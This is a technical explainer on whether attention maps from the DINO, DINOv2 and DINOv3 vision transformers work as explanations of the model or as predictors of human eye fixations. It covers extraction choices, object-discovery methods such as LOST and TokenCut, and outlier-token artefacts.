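# Attention maps in vision transformers as saliency maps, and predicting human fixations with DINO and DINOv2

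## Vision transformers, DINO and the three meanings of "saliency map"

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a set of vectors. The vectors exchange information through self-attention, which computes, for each vector, a set of weights over all of them. Researchers often overlay one vector's weights on the image as a heatmap and interpret the bright regions as where the model "looks". The heatmaps are unusually tidy in DINO, a model that researchers at Facebook (now Meta) trained on unlabeled images in 2021. Its bright regions tend to cover whole objects, and they resemble the places where people's eyes come to rest.

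People use such heatmaps either to explain the network or as a cheap substitute for an eye tracker. The first use depends on whether attention shows what the model uses to produce its output, and the second on whether it shows where people look. These questions are easy to confuse, partly because people call the heatmaps "saliency maps" in both cases. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the network produces its attention weights, what DINO's training rewards and what an eye tracker measures.

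### From image to attention weights

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, an architecture built for text, to pieces of images instead of words. For example, the network cuts a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear projection turns them into a vector of fixed length, called a patch token. In general, an image of *H* × *W* pixels with patches of *P* × *P* pixels yields *N* = *HW*/*P*² patch tokens.

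The network adds one more vector to these, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned value for every image. The class token gathers information about the whole image, and a classifier on top of the network normally takes only its final state as input. The network also adds a learned position embedding to every token, because the tokens don't otherwise encode where each patch came from. The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller models. In each layer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's current value.

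Inside a layer, let *Z* be the matrix whose rows are the *N* + 1 tokens. An attention head multiplies *Z* by three learned matrices:

$$Q = ZW_Q, \quad K = ZW_K, \quad V = ZW_V$$

Row *i* of *Q* is the query of token *i*, and the matching rows of *K* and *V* are its key and its value. The head then computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

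where *D<sub>h</sub>* is the length of one query or key. Written out for a single pair of tokens, with *q* and *k* for individual queries and keys, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}$$

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. The dot product is large when a query and a key point the same way, and dividing by the square root of *D<sub>h</sub>* stops it from growing with the number of dimensions in the vectors. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 along each row. Token *i* then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the query as a question, the key as a measure of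 a token's relevance to it, and the value as the information sent in reply. The paper also notes that the softmax makes tokens compete, since more weight on one patch means less on the others.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, and mixes their outputs with another matrix. The small model ViT-S has tokens of length 384 and six heads, so *D<sub>h</sub>* is 64. An attention map is the class token's row of *A*, without the entry for the class token itself, with the remaining 196 weights reshaped into a 14 × 14 grid. There is one map per head per layer, or 72 for ViT-S.

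The formula gives two reasons to read the map with caution. First, the map shows *A*, but the class token receives *AV*, so a patch with a large weight and a very short value vector contributes little. Second, a patch token in the last layer no longer describes only its own patch. Dosovitskiy et al. found heads that attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, so content from elsewhere may have moved into a token long before the last layer. A bright square therefore shows the token's position, but not necessarily where its content came from.

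### How DINO learns without labels

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO as self-distillation with no labels. Distillation means training one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Normally the teacher is already trained, but DINO's teacher has the same architecture as the student, and its weights are derived from the student's during training.

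Each training step starts from a photograph, from which the program cuts several random crops. Two are global crops, which typically cover more than half of the image and enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels. The others are local crops, smaller pieces at 96 × 96. The program also changes colours and blurs some crops. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the global ones. Each network passes its class token through a projection head, a small network that outputs *K* scores, and a softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution. The *K* categories have no names, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. With *s*(*x*) for the student's scores on crop *x* and *t*(*x*) for the teacher's, the distributions are

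$$P_s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\tau_s}\right), \qquad P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{t(x)-c}{\tau_t}\right)$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy between them, summed over every global crop *x* and every other crop *x′* of the same photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{x' \neq x}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k$$

Gradient descent updates only the student, and the loss is small when the student's output distribution for one crop of an image matches the teacher's for another. If the student gets a dog's ear and the teacher gets the whole dog, the student has to match the teacher's output from the ear alone.

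The two networks can match trivially by giving the same output for every image. In this collapse, either one category takes all the probability or every category gets an equal share. Centring counteracts the first form by subtracting *c*, a running average of the teacher's scores over recent batches, so that no single category dominates for every image. On its own, however, it pushes the output towards equal shares. Sharpening counteracts this by giving the teacher a low temperature, but on its own it pushes towards a single category. The teacher's temperature τ<sub>t</sub> rises from 0.04 to 0.07 early in training, while the student's τ<sub>s</sub> stays at 0.1. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed. Without centring, the entropy of the teacher's output fell to zero, which corresponds to a single category, and without sharpening it went to its maximum, log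 *K*, which corresponds to equal shares.

After each step the teacher's weights θ<sub>t</sub> move slightly towards the student's weights θ<sub>s</sub>:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$$

with λ rising from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training. The slowness matters a great deal. A teacher that simply copied the student left the features useless, with 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories) when a nearest-neighbour classifier used them. The moving average gave 72.8%. Caron and colleagues also found that the averaged teacher outperformed the student throughout training, much as an ensemble of models outperforms its members, so the student always had something better to imitate.

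This procedure doesn't reward the network for finding object outlines or matching human gaze, but the outlines still appear in its attention. Caron and colleagues took the class token's attention in the last layer, kept the patches that held 60% of it, and compared the resulting shape with object outlines from the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. With the best head of each model, DINO scored 45.9%, the same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3%, and a network with random weights scored 22.0%. DINO's score is poor for a segmentation method, but it is 18.6 points above that of the supervised network, which beat random weights by only 5.3 points.

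In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO-style models with parts of the training recipe removed to see which parts matter. Their main test of whether patch tokens carry meaning takes a point on one object, such as a cat's ear, and checks whether the most similar patch token in a photograph of another cat is also on its ear. The full DINO recipe got 32.0% of these matches right, and two global crops alone got 31.2%. The score fell to 20.1% when the same crop was used twice with different colour changes, and to 7.3% when the crops came from two different images of the same category. Local crops did help classification, raising nearest-neighbour accuracy from 72.4% to 79.1%. So the meaning in the patch tokens comes mostly from agreement between two framings of the same scene. This might also explain the attention maps, since the main object is usually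 what two framings share, but Sunagad and colleagues did not measure attention.

### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 added

| | DINO (2021) | DINOv2 (2023) | DINOv3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training set | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 142 million images | 1,689 million images |
| Largest vision transformer | 85 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 6.7 billion |
| Patch width in pixels | 16 or 8 | 14 | 16 |
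| What the losses act on | class token | class token, masked patch tokens | the same, plus similarities between patch tokens |

For *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) collected 1.2 billion images from the web and kept those that resembled images in existing curated collections. A model trained on the selected images scored 82.3% on iNaturalist 2018, a test of recognising species, compared with 68.0% for a model trained on the same number of unselected images.

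They also added a loss on the patch tokens, which an earlier method called iBOT had introduced. The program hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must match the teacher's output at each hidden position *i*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_i P_{t,i}\log P_{s,i}$$

Here each *P* is a distribution over categories, as before, and the product is taken over those categories. This loss trains patch tokens directly, whereas the original DINO loss affects them only through the class token. The ADE20K benchmark tests how well a model labels every pixel in a scene, scored by the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. In Oquab and colleagues' ablation, masking raised this score from 44.2% to 47.1%. The masked loss still needs the class-token loss, though. When Sunagad and colleagues trained a model on the masked loss alone, only 6.8% of its matches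 were correct.

DINOv2 also adds a regulariser called KoLeo, which spreads the features of different images apart, and a short final training phase at 518 × 518 pixels, where the patches form a 37 × 37 grid. Oquab and colleagues trained their largest model first and distilled it into smaller ones. On all twelve benchmarks they tried, the distilled ViT-L beat a ViT-L trained from scratch.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran the same algorithm for finding objects without labels on patch features from DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The original DINO outlined objects very well. DINOv2 failed despite its better patch tokens, and they attributed the failure partly to artefacts in its features. Claims about "DINO" therefore need to specify the version.

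For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues selected their main training set from about 17 billion Instagram images and replaced the learned position embeddings with rotary ones, which depend on the relative position of two patches. The model also has four registers, extra tokens that store global information. At this scale, classification kept improving after about 200,000 training steps, but segmentation got worse as the patch tokens lost local information and grew increasingly similar to the class token.

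The remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Let *X<sub>S</sub>* hold the student's patch tokens for one image, each scaled to length 1, and *X<sub>G</sub>* those of the checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

Each product is a table of the similarity between every pair of patches, and the norm adds up the squared differences between the two tables. The tokens can therefore change as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. The loss repaired features that had already degraded, with large gains within 10,000 steps, and its best version raised the ADE20K score from 50.3 to 55.7. The model was then trained briefly at higher resolution and distilled into models of 21 million to 800 million parameters, and a matching text encoder was trained. With a linear classifier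 on frozen features, the largest DINOv3 scores 55.9 on ADE20K, against 49.5 for DINOv2, and it beats both earlier generations at finding objects. The distilled models are still commonly used for comparison, for example in *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of medical ultrasound.

### From eye movements to a fixation map

People see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina, so their eyes jump from place to place (saccades) and pause in between (fixations). An eye tracker records a stream of gaze positions, which software must divide into saccades and fixations. Tests of saliency models usually use only the fixations, according to *TurkerGaze* (2015), a webcam eye-tracking project.

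One common rule sets a speed limit and counts slower stretches of gaze as fixations. Researchers choose the limit, and they do not fully agree on what a fixation is. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018), in *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?*, surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers and found that their definitions seemed to vary even more than those in the literature. The differences did not appear to be related to the researchers' background or experience.

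Making the map is simple. One marks every viewer's fixations as points on a blank canvas the size of the image, then replaces each point with a Gaussian blob:

$$F(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{f} w_f \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_f)^2+(y-y_f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here (*x<sub>f</sub>*, *y<sub>f</sub>*) is the position of fixation *f*, *w<sub>f</sub>* is its weight, σ sets the width of the blur, and *Z* is now a constant that makes the map sum to 1. The result is a probability density, which gives the chance that a fixation lands at each place. The blur represents measurement error, which for the tracker in *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) was around 1 degree of visual angle, or about one centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away.

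Two laboratories can get quite different maps from the same recordings. *Object category understanding via eye fixations on freehand sketches* (2017) weights each fixation by its duration and spreads it into a blob with a σ of 1 degree. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) uses a σ of 0.25 degrees, so each blob covers a sixteenth of the area, and it includes only the first four fixations after the initial one. SALICON, the largest "fixation" dataset when *Learning Gaussian Representation for Eye Fixation Prediction* (2024) surveyed them, uses mouse clicks as a stand-in for gaze.

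### Three maps with one name

The tutorial *Introduction to Eye Tracking* (2024) calls the blurred map of recorded fixations a saliency map. The term also covers predictions of such a map, going back to the early model of Itti, Koch and Niebur, which combined features like colour and contrast. Both are fixation maps, one measured and one predicted. In neural network research, the term refers to an explanation map, a heatmap of the parts of an image on which a model's output depends. In salient object detection, it refers to an object mask, the outline of the main object. Some papers combine these meanings. For example, *SID4VAM* (2019), a benchmark of synthetic images, scores predicted saliency against human fixations and also by how much of it falls inside the mask of a salient region.

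If twenty people looked at a photograph of a person walking a dog on a lead, a blurred map of their fixations would probably have a tight peak on the person's face and another on the dog's head, with very little on the coat or the legs. An object mask of the same photograph fills in the whole person, shoes included, at the same value as the face. Whether the mask includes the dog depends on the dataset's rules, and the lead may well be left out.

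The explanation map depends on which output it is meant to explain. If a classifier on top of the network outputs "dog lead" because the network responds to the strap, the map should be bright along the strap. But the network may instead have learned that a person and a dog side by side on grass usually come with a lead. The correct map is then bright on the dog, the hand and the grass, though it would look wrong to most people, and painting out the lead would hardly change the output. For the output "park", the trees may be bright instead, while the fixation map and the mask stay the same. DINO by itself has no named outputs, so an explanation map for it requires first choosing an output, such as that of a classifier trained on the class token.

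The three kinds of map also fail in different ways. A fixation map is wrong if people look elsewhere, and an object mask is wrong if it misses the object's edge. An explanation map is wrong if changing the highlighted region doesn't change the model's output, and one that passes this test is usually called faithful.

The class token's attention map for the park photograph is a fourth picture, and the way it is computed doesn't guarantee that it matches any of the other three. (It could hardly isolate the lead, because the strap is only a few pixels wide and shares every 16-pixel patch with the grass behind it.) We would have to compare the attention map with an explanation map to test whether it shows what the model uses, and with a fixation map to test whether it shows where people look. Caron and colleagues' overlap scores compare attention maps with object masks, so they don't answer either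 question.

Some evidence suggests that the image regions people look at can differ from those most useful to a network. Dallain and colleagues showed a classifier only small regions of an image, chosen either by DINO's attention or by models built to predict human gaze. The classifier performed better with DINO's regions. It ran on DINO's own features, which favors DINO's maps. Still, if predicting gaze were the same task as finding the regions most useful to this classifier, the gaze models should have done better.

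## Extracting an attention map: which layer, which heads, which token

ViT-S/16, the small vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, computes 72 class-token attention maps for each image, so a published heatmap depends on the choice of layer and heads. It also depends on which token's weights are shown, the patch size and the input resolution. Changing these settings can move the brightest spot to a different object.

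### From photograph to heatmap

For ViT-S/16 and a 224-pixel image, the procedure goes like this:

1. Resize the photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, normalise its colours as in training, and run it through the network.
2. At the chosen layer, collect each head's attention matrix *A*. With 196 patch tokens and one class token, *A* is 197 × 197, and the six heads together hold 232,854 weights. Many implementations use a fused operation that never stores *A*, and then one has to recompute it from the queries and keys.
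3. Take the first row of each matrix, which holds the class token's 197 weights. (The first column holds something else, the weight that each token gives to the class token.)
4. Drop the first entry, the class token's weight on itself. For a model with registers, drop their entries too. DINOv3 has four, so its matrix at this size is 201 × 201 and five entries go.
5. Reshape the remaining 196 weights into a 14 × 14 grid, row by row.
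6. Combine the six grids into one.
7. Upsample the result by a factor of 16. Interpolation makes the map look smooth, but it still contains only 196 independent numbers.
8. To compare the map with fixations, blur it with a Gaussian and divide by the sum, so that it becomes a probability density.

Counting rows *r* and columns *c* from zero, step 5 for head *h* is

$$M_h(r,c) = A^{(h)}_{0,\;1+14r+c}$$

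For example, the patch in row 5, column 9 is entry 80. It covers pixels 80 to 95 from the top and 144 to 159 from the left.

Step 4 affects how much each head contributes when the maps are averaged. If one head's class token puts 0.9 of its attention on itself, that head's map sums to only 0.1 and contributes little to a plain average. Rescaling every map to sum to 1 gives the heads equal influence, but it also amplifies heads that moved little information from the patches. Papers often don't report whether they rescale the maps.

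In step 1, the standard preprocessing for classification causes a problem for gaze data. It crops the image to its centre, as Caron and colleagues did in their accuracy tests, which discards every fixation near the edges. Resizing the whole image avoids this but distorts photographs that aren't square.

### Mean, maximum or a single head

Suppose the photograph shows a person walking a dog, and the six heads give these weights to two of the patches (the numbers are invented):

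| Patch | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's face | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.08 |
| Dog's head | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.20 |

The mean across heads peaks on the face because every head gives it moderate weight. The maximum peaks on the dog only because head 2 gives it high weight, and it would peak on empty sky if head 2 gave high weight to that instead.

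The mean favours places that many heads attend to, while the maximum keeps whatever any single head attends to. The maximum makes sense if heads specialise, because an object that only one head attends to loses most of its brightness in the mean. Caron and colleagues showed examples from DINO in which different heads attended to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

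How much heads specialise varies between models. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, trained a large model with the DINOv2 recipe and registers, then averaged its last-layer attention maps over the ImageNet validation images. Most of its 16 heads concentrated on the centre of the image. When heads are this similar, the choice between mean and maximum probably matters less. Nozawa and colleagues then added two losses that tie groups of heads to particular image regions, and the heads spread out. They took the mean over heads, marked every patch above the map's average as foreground, and measured the overlap with object masks on a subset of ImageNet. The overlap rose from 63.7% to 67.3%, but classification became slightly worse.

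Using one head is the third option, and it can work well or badly. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, turned each of the six last-layer maps of DINO's ViT-S/16 into a box around the supposed main object. They scored the boxes by CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the box overlaps a labelled object's box by more than half (shared area divided by combined area). On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, the heads scored:

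| Head | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorLoc, % | 25.9 | 36.2 | 32.1 | 21.6 | 45.8 | 35.5 |

Head 4 was also the best on two other datasets. Picking a head separately for each image, by choosing the one whose box agreed most with the other five, hardly helped. This method scored 46.1% on VOC 2007 and did slightly worse than head 4 on COCO20k, a set of about 20,000 everyday scenes.

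The index 4 applies only to this set of trained weights, because training doesn't fix the order of the heads. Anyone who wants to use a single head has to select it again for each model, on different images from those used for the final score. ViT-B has 144 heads, and the one that scores best on the test images will do so partly by luck. The best head for objects may also not be the best for gaze, and comparisons with eye tracking have sorted DINO's heads into three groups that behave differently.

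### Last layer or an earlier one

Most papers follow Caron and colleagues in using the last layer. This makes sense for DINO because the training loss acts on the class token's final state, and the last layer is where that token last collects information from the patches.

Caron and colleagues' overlap test with object masks also used the last layer. When they repeated it with 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 44.7%, the supervised network 23.7% and random weights 21.8%. Much of the random network's score comes from the threshold, which keeps the patches holding 60% of the attention. If attention is nearly uniform, those patches cover about 60% of the image. For an object that fills a quarter of the image, the chance overlap would then be 15% of the image and the combined area 70%. Dividing the two gives a score of 21%, only slightly below the supervised network's.

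*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri et al., 2022) repeated the test at every layer of ViT-B/16 for six training methods, using outlines from the PartImageNet dataset. In all six networks, the best head's overlap levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then fell around the middle of the network in the supervised model and in CLIP, which learns from image captions. In these two models, the later maps turn into sparse patterns that repeat across heads and seem to have no spatial meaning. Three other models trained without labels (MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT) produced overlaps comparable to DINO's.

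The supervised network does separate objects from background, but the separation is gone from its attention maps by the last layer, where Caron and colleagues measured it in 2021. An early or middle layer is therefore the better source for a supervised model. DINO isn't unique among self-supervised models in this respect, though supervised networks still find objects less well than DINO does. *Spec²R* (2026) repairs the patch features of three supervised models and reports gains of up to 30 points of CorLoc on VOC 2007, but none of the three surpassed DINO.

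One can also combine all the layers, as attention rollout does by multiplying their attention matrices together.

### Class token or patch token

The class token's row gives one map for the whole image, with no need to choose a patch. A patch token's row shows where that patch gets its information, and there are 196 such rows per head. *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows an example in which patches on one object give maps that highlight different regions of that object. Patch maps are useful for exploring an image by hand, but using one to predict fixations would require choosing the patch in advance.

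Averaging over all the patch rows avoids this:

$$\bar{M}_j = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i=1}^{196} A_{ij}$$

Averaging the attention maps of all patches shows how much weight patch *j* receives from the average patch. Walmer and colleagues found that these averaged maps overlap with objects about as well as the class token's maps do. In CLIP, the averaged maps from the last layer overlapped with objects much better than those from the layers before it.

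Patch rows have two drawbacks. First, Walmer and colleagues found heads in every model that attend to a neighbouring patch at a fixed offset, for instance always the one above. A map from such a head shows a position relative to the query and reveals little about the image's content. Second, the last layer's patch rows determine only the final patch tokens. Changing these rows wouldn't change the output of a classifier that takes only the class token as input, so they can't explain that output. The second drawback doesn't matter for predicting gaze, and the averaged map is worth trying alongside the class token's.

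### Patch size and input resolution

Smaller patches give a finer map but require much more computation. At 224 pixels, ViT-S/16 has only a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so a blocky map isn't necessarily the result of a mistake. ViT-S/8 has 784 patches in a 28 × 28 grid, and each attention matrix is about 16 times as large. Caron and colleagues measured 180 images per second for ViT-S/8 and 1,007 for ViT-S/16 on the same graphics card. Enlarging the input also refines the grid, provided one interpolates the position embeddings to fit. Caron and colleagues' best-known pictures combine both methods, using 8-pixel patches at 480 × 480 pixels to get a 60 × 60 grid and 3,601 tokens.

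Smaller patches give attention maps sharper edges, but the maps don't reliably match objects more closely. In the overlap test, DINO scored slightly lower with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones.

For predicting fixations, the useful resolution of an attention map depends on how much the measured fixation map is blurred. If a 224-pixel-wide photograph filled 20 degrees of the viewers' visual field, one degree is 11.2 pixels and a 16-pixel patch is 1.4 degrees wide. When the fixation map is blurred with a Gaussian with a σ of 1 degree, a 14 × 14 grid loses fairly little. With a σ of 0.25 degrees, each measured peak is narrower than a patch, and the finer 28 × 28 grid may be worth the extra computation. Raw weights from the two grids aren't comparable, because the finer grid spreads the same total over four times as many patches.

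### LOST and TokenCut: objects from patch features

The class token's attention isn't the only way to find objects in DINO, and it isn't the best. LOST, the method that Siméoni, Puy and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares patches with each other. It takes each patch's key vectors from the last layer and joins those of all six heads into one vector of 384 numbers. Two patches count as similar if the dot product of their vectors is not negative. LOST then proceeds in three steps:

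1. It selects the patch with the fewest similar patches as a seed. This assumes that an object covers less of the image than the background does, so that its patches have fewer matches.
2. It takes the 100 patches with the fewest matches and adds those similar to the seed.
3. It marks every patch that is similar, on average, to this group, and keeps the connected region around the seed.

LOST scored highest on VOC 2007 with keys, at 61.9%, compared with 50.5% with values and 30.8% with queries. It scored 16.9% with a supervised transformer.

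TokenCut, by Wang and colleagues, replaces the seed with a calculation over all patches at once. It builds a graph in which the edge between patches *i* and *j* has weight *E<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 if the cosine similarity of their keys is at least 0.2, and 0.00001 otherwise. The aim is to divide the set *V* of all patches into two groups, *S* and *T*, with weak connections between them relative to each group's total connections:

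$$\mathrm{Ncut}(S,T) = \frac{C(S,T)}{C(S,V)} + \frac{C(S,T)}{C(T,V)}$$

Here *C* adds up the edge weights between two sets. The denominators stop the method from simply splitting off a single patch. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, but if the patches may take any real value instead of one of two labels, the problem becomes an eigenvector equation:

$$(D-E)\,y = \lambda D y$$

where *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total edge weight. The smallest eigenvalue is zero and has the same value for every patch in its eigenvector, which divides nothing. TokenCut therefore uses the eigenvector of the second-smallest eigenvalue and splits the patches at its mean. The side containing the largest absolute value counts as the object, and the method keeps one connected region of it.

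With the same DINO ViT-S/16, the three approaches compare as follows:

| CorLoc, % | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best class-token head | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

DINO's patch features therefore contain more information about objects than its class-token maps show. DINOv2 and DINOv3 do much worse on this test. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran TokenCut on the keys of the base-size models and got 47.7% for DINOv2 and 42.5% for DINOv3 on VOC 2007. They traced the drop to smooth spatial patterns that appear in the keys even when the input is white noise. On real photographs, these patterns account for more than half of the variation between patches, so TokenCut groups patches by the pattern instead of by object. Scaling the patterns down, without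 retraining, raised the scores to 65.4% for DINOv2 and 68.1% for DINOv3.

The choice of feature may also matter. In the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues used the final patch tokens instead of the keys and got 66.1% with their largest model, though the two results are hard to compare because the models differ in size.

### Object-DINO: selecting heads across the network

LOST and TokenCut use keys from every head of the last layer. In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) question using only keys and only the last layer. They argue that the class token has to summarise the whole image, including texture and context, which blurs the information about objects in its attention.

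Their method, Object-DINO, ignores the class token. For every head in every layer, it scales the patches' queries, keys and values to length 1 and computes three similarity matrices. With *R* standing for the scaled queries, keys or values in turn,

$$A_R = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{RR^\top}{\tau}\right), \qquad A_{\text{ens}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_Q + A_K + A_V\right)$$

Each of these matrices compares vectors of the same type, whereas ordinary attention compares queries with keys. The cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1 and are divided by a temperature τ of 60, so the largest weight in a row can exceed the smallest by only about 3.4%. The softmax therefore does little more than rescale the similarities.

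For each image, Object-DINO flattens each head's combined matrix into a vector and sorts the heads into five groups with *k*-means clustering. It treats the group with the most last-layer heads as object-centric. Rawlekar and colleagues chose five groups because that number scored best on a standard measure of cluster quality, but the score varied only from 1.717 to 1.737 across three to ten groups, so the choice is close to arbitrary.

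Across 4,000 COCO images, the object-centric group regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10, where layer 11 is the last. Four of the 12 heads in the last layer were rarely in the group. In a DINOv3 example, two of these four heads missed parts of a man, and the other two included much of the background. A larger 24-layer model showed a similar spread over its last few layers. MAE did too, though its maps were noisier.

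The selection rule presupposes part of this result. Since the object-centric group is by definition the one with the most last-layer heads, it can't count as a discovery that such heads are most common in the last layer. The finding that heads in earlier layers have similar patterns doesn't depend on the rule in this way, and the tests on object discovery support it. Rawlekar and colleagues put the selected heads' combined matrices into TokenCut's graph in place of the last-layer keys:

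| CorLoc, % | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, TokenCut | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, with Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, selected last-layer heads only | 27.5 | 31.4 | 20.5 |
| DINOv3, with Object-DINO | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

For DINOv3 on VOC 2007, selecting heads within the last layer added 1.5 points, and including the earlier layers added another 3.3. Selecting heads using queries, keys and values together also worked better than using any one of them alone, and keys were the best single choice.

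Object-DINO's gains are consistent, but its baselines are strangely low. Lin and colleagues got about 40% or more on VOC 2007 from plain TokenCut with every DINOv2 and DINOv3 model they tried, including the smallest. Object-DINO's improved scores are well below that. Its test of different weights for the three matrices raises further doubt, because the best VOC 2007 score there is 19.8%, which matches neither main result. It is unclear whether head selection would still help with a properly working baseline.

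Rawlekar and colleagues also used the maps to guide language models that describe images, by giving extra weight to words that fit the highlighted regions. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 26.2% to 18.4%, which equalled the best earlier method in their comparison.

Object-DINO is a reason to include maps from the last third of the network in a fixation predictor and to learn their weights from data. It isn't evidence that the class-token maps of the selected heads are better, because the method doesn't use those maps.

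### Why an object mask is not a fixation map

CorLoc and mask overlap measure how well a method covers the object, but viewers don't spread their fixations evenly over objects. Suppose a person fills 40 of the 196 patches and the face takes up two of them. A perfect mask, normalized into a probability distribution, assigns the face 2/40, or 5%, of the fixations. If viewers direct half of their fixations to the face, the mask underestimates its share by a factor of ten. The mask also assigns zero probability to the area outside the person, where some fixations will land.

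LOST and TokenCut are also limited to one region each. Wang and colleagues note that TokenCut picks the largest salient part of an image, which may not be the object the annotators marked, and that it misses one of two overlapping objects. In the dog-walking photograph, it could return the person without the dog, or merge the two. It would probably miss a small sign in the background that everyone reads.

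The eigenvector that TokenCut splits to make its mask varies from patch to patch and looks more like a fixation map than the mask does. But its values measure how clearly a patch belongs to one side of the cut. A patch in the middle of a plain coat can score as high as one on the face, because the calculation doesn't distinguish the parts of an object that people look at from the parts they ignore.

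## Artefacts in DINOv2 attention maps and how to remove them

An attention map can also fail by peaking on an empty part of the image, such as plain sky. This is common in the larger DINOv2 models and rare in the original DINO, although DINOv2 is stronger on most tasks. DINOv2 can be stronger and still have this fault because its training losses do not penalise a messy attention map. If a large network gets better outputs by using a few patch tokens for something other than their patches, training can push it to do so even if the map gets worse.

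### Outlier tokens

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, tracked down the bright spots after noticing that LOST, which finds objects by comparing patches, worked poorly on DINOv2. They looked at the norm of each patch token at the network's output, meaning the length of the vector:

$$\|z_i\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_d z_{i,d}^2}$$

In the giant DINOv2 model, ViT-g/14, most token norms lay between 0 and 100, but a separate cluster lay far above. Darcet and colleagues called every token with a norm above 150 an outlier. Outliers made up 2.37% of all tokens, or about six of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image. OpenCLIP (trained on captions) and DeiT-III (trained with labels) also had outliers, but DINO had none.

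The outliers separate from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, only the three largest had them. They tend to appear at patches that closely resemble their four neighbours, usually plain background. They are also more common near the image's border, and at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens were outliers. Outliers near the border are a problem for predicting gaze because people tend to fixate near the middle of an image (the centre bias).

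To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens from DINOv2-g:

| Linear model's task | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch position, % correct | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet category, % correct | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft type, % correct | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
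| Car type, % correct | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

An outlier token from a patch of empty sky can contain enough information to identify an aircraft elsewhere in the photograph, but it has lost much of the information about the patch's own position and pixels.

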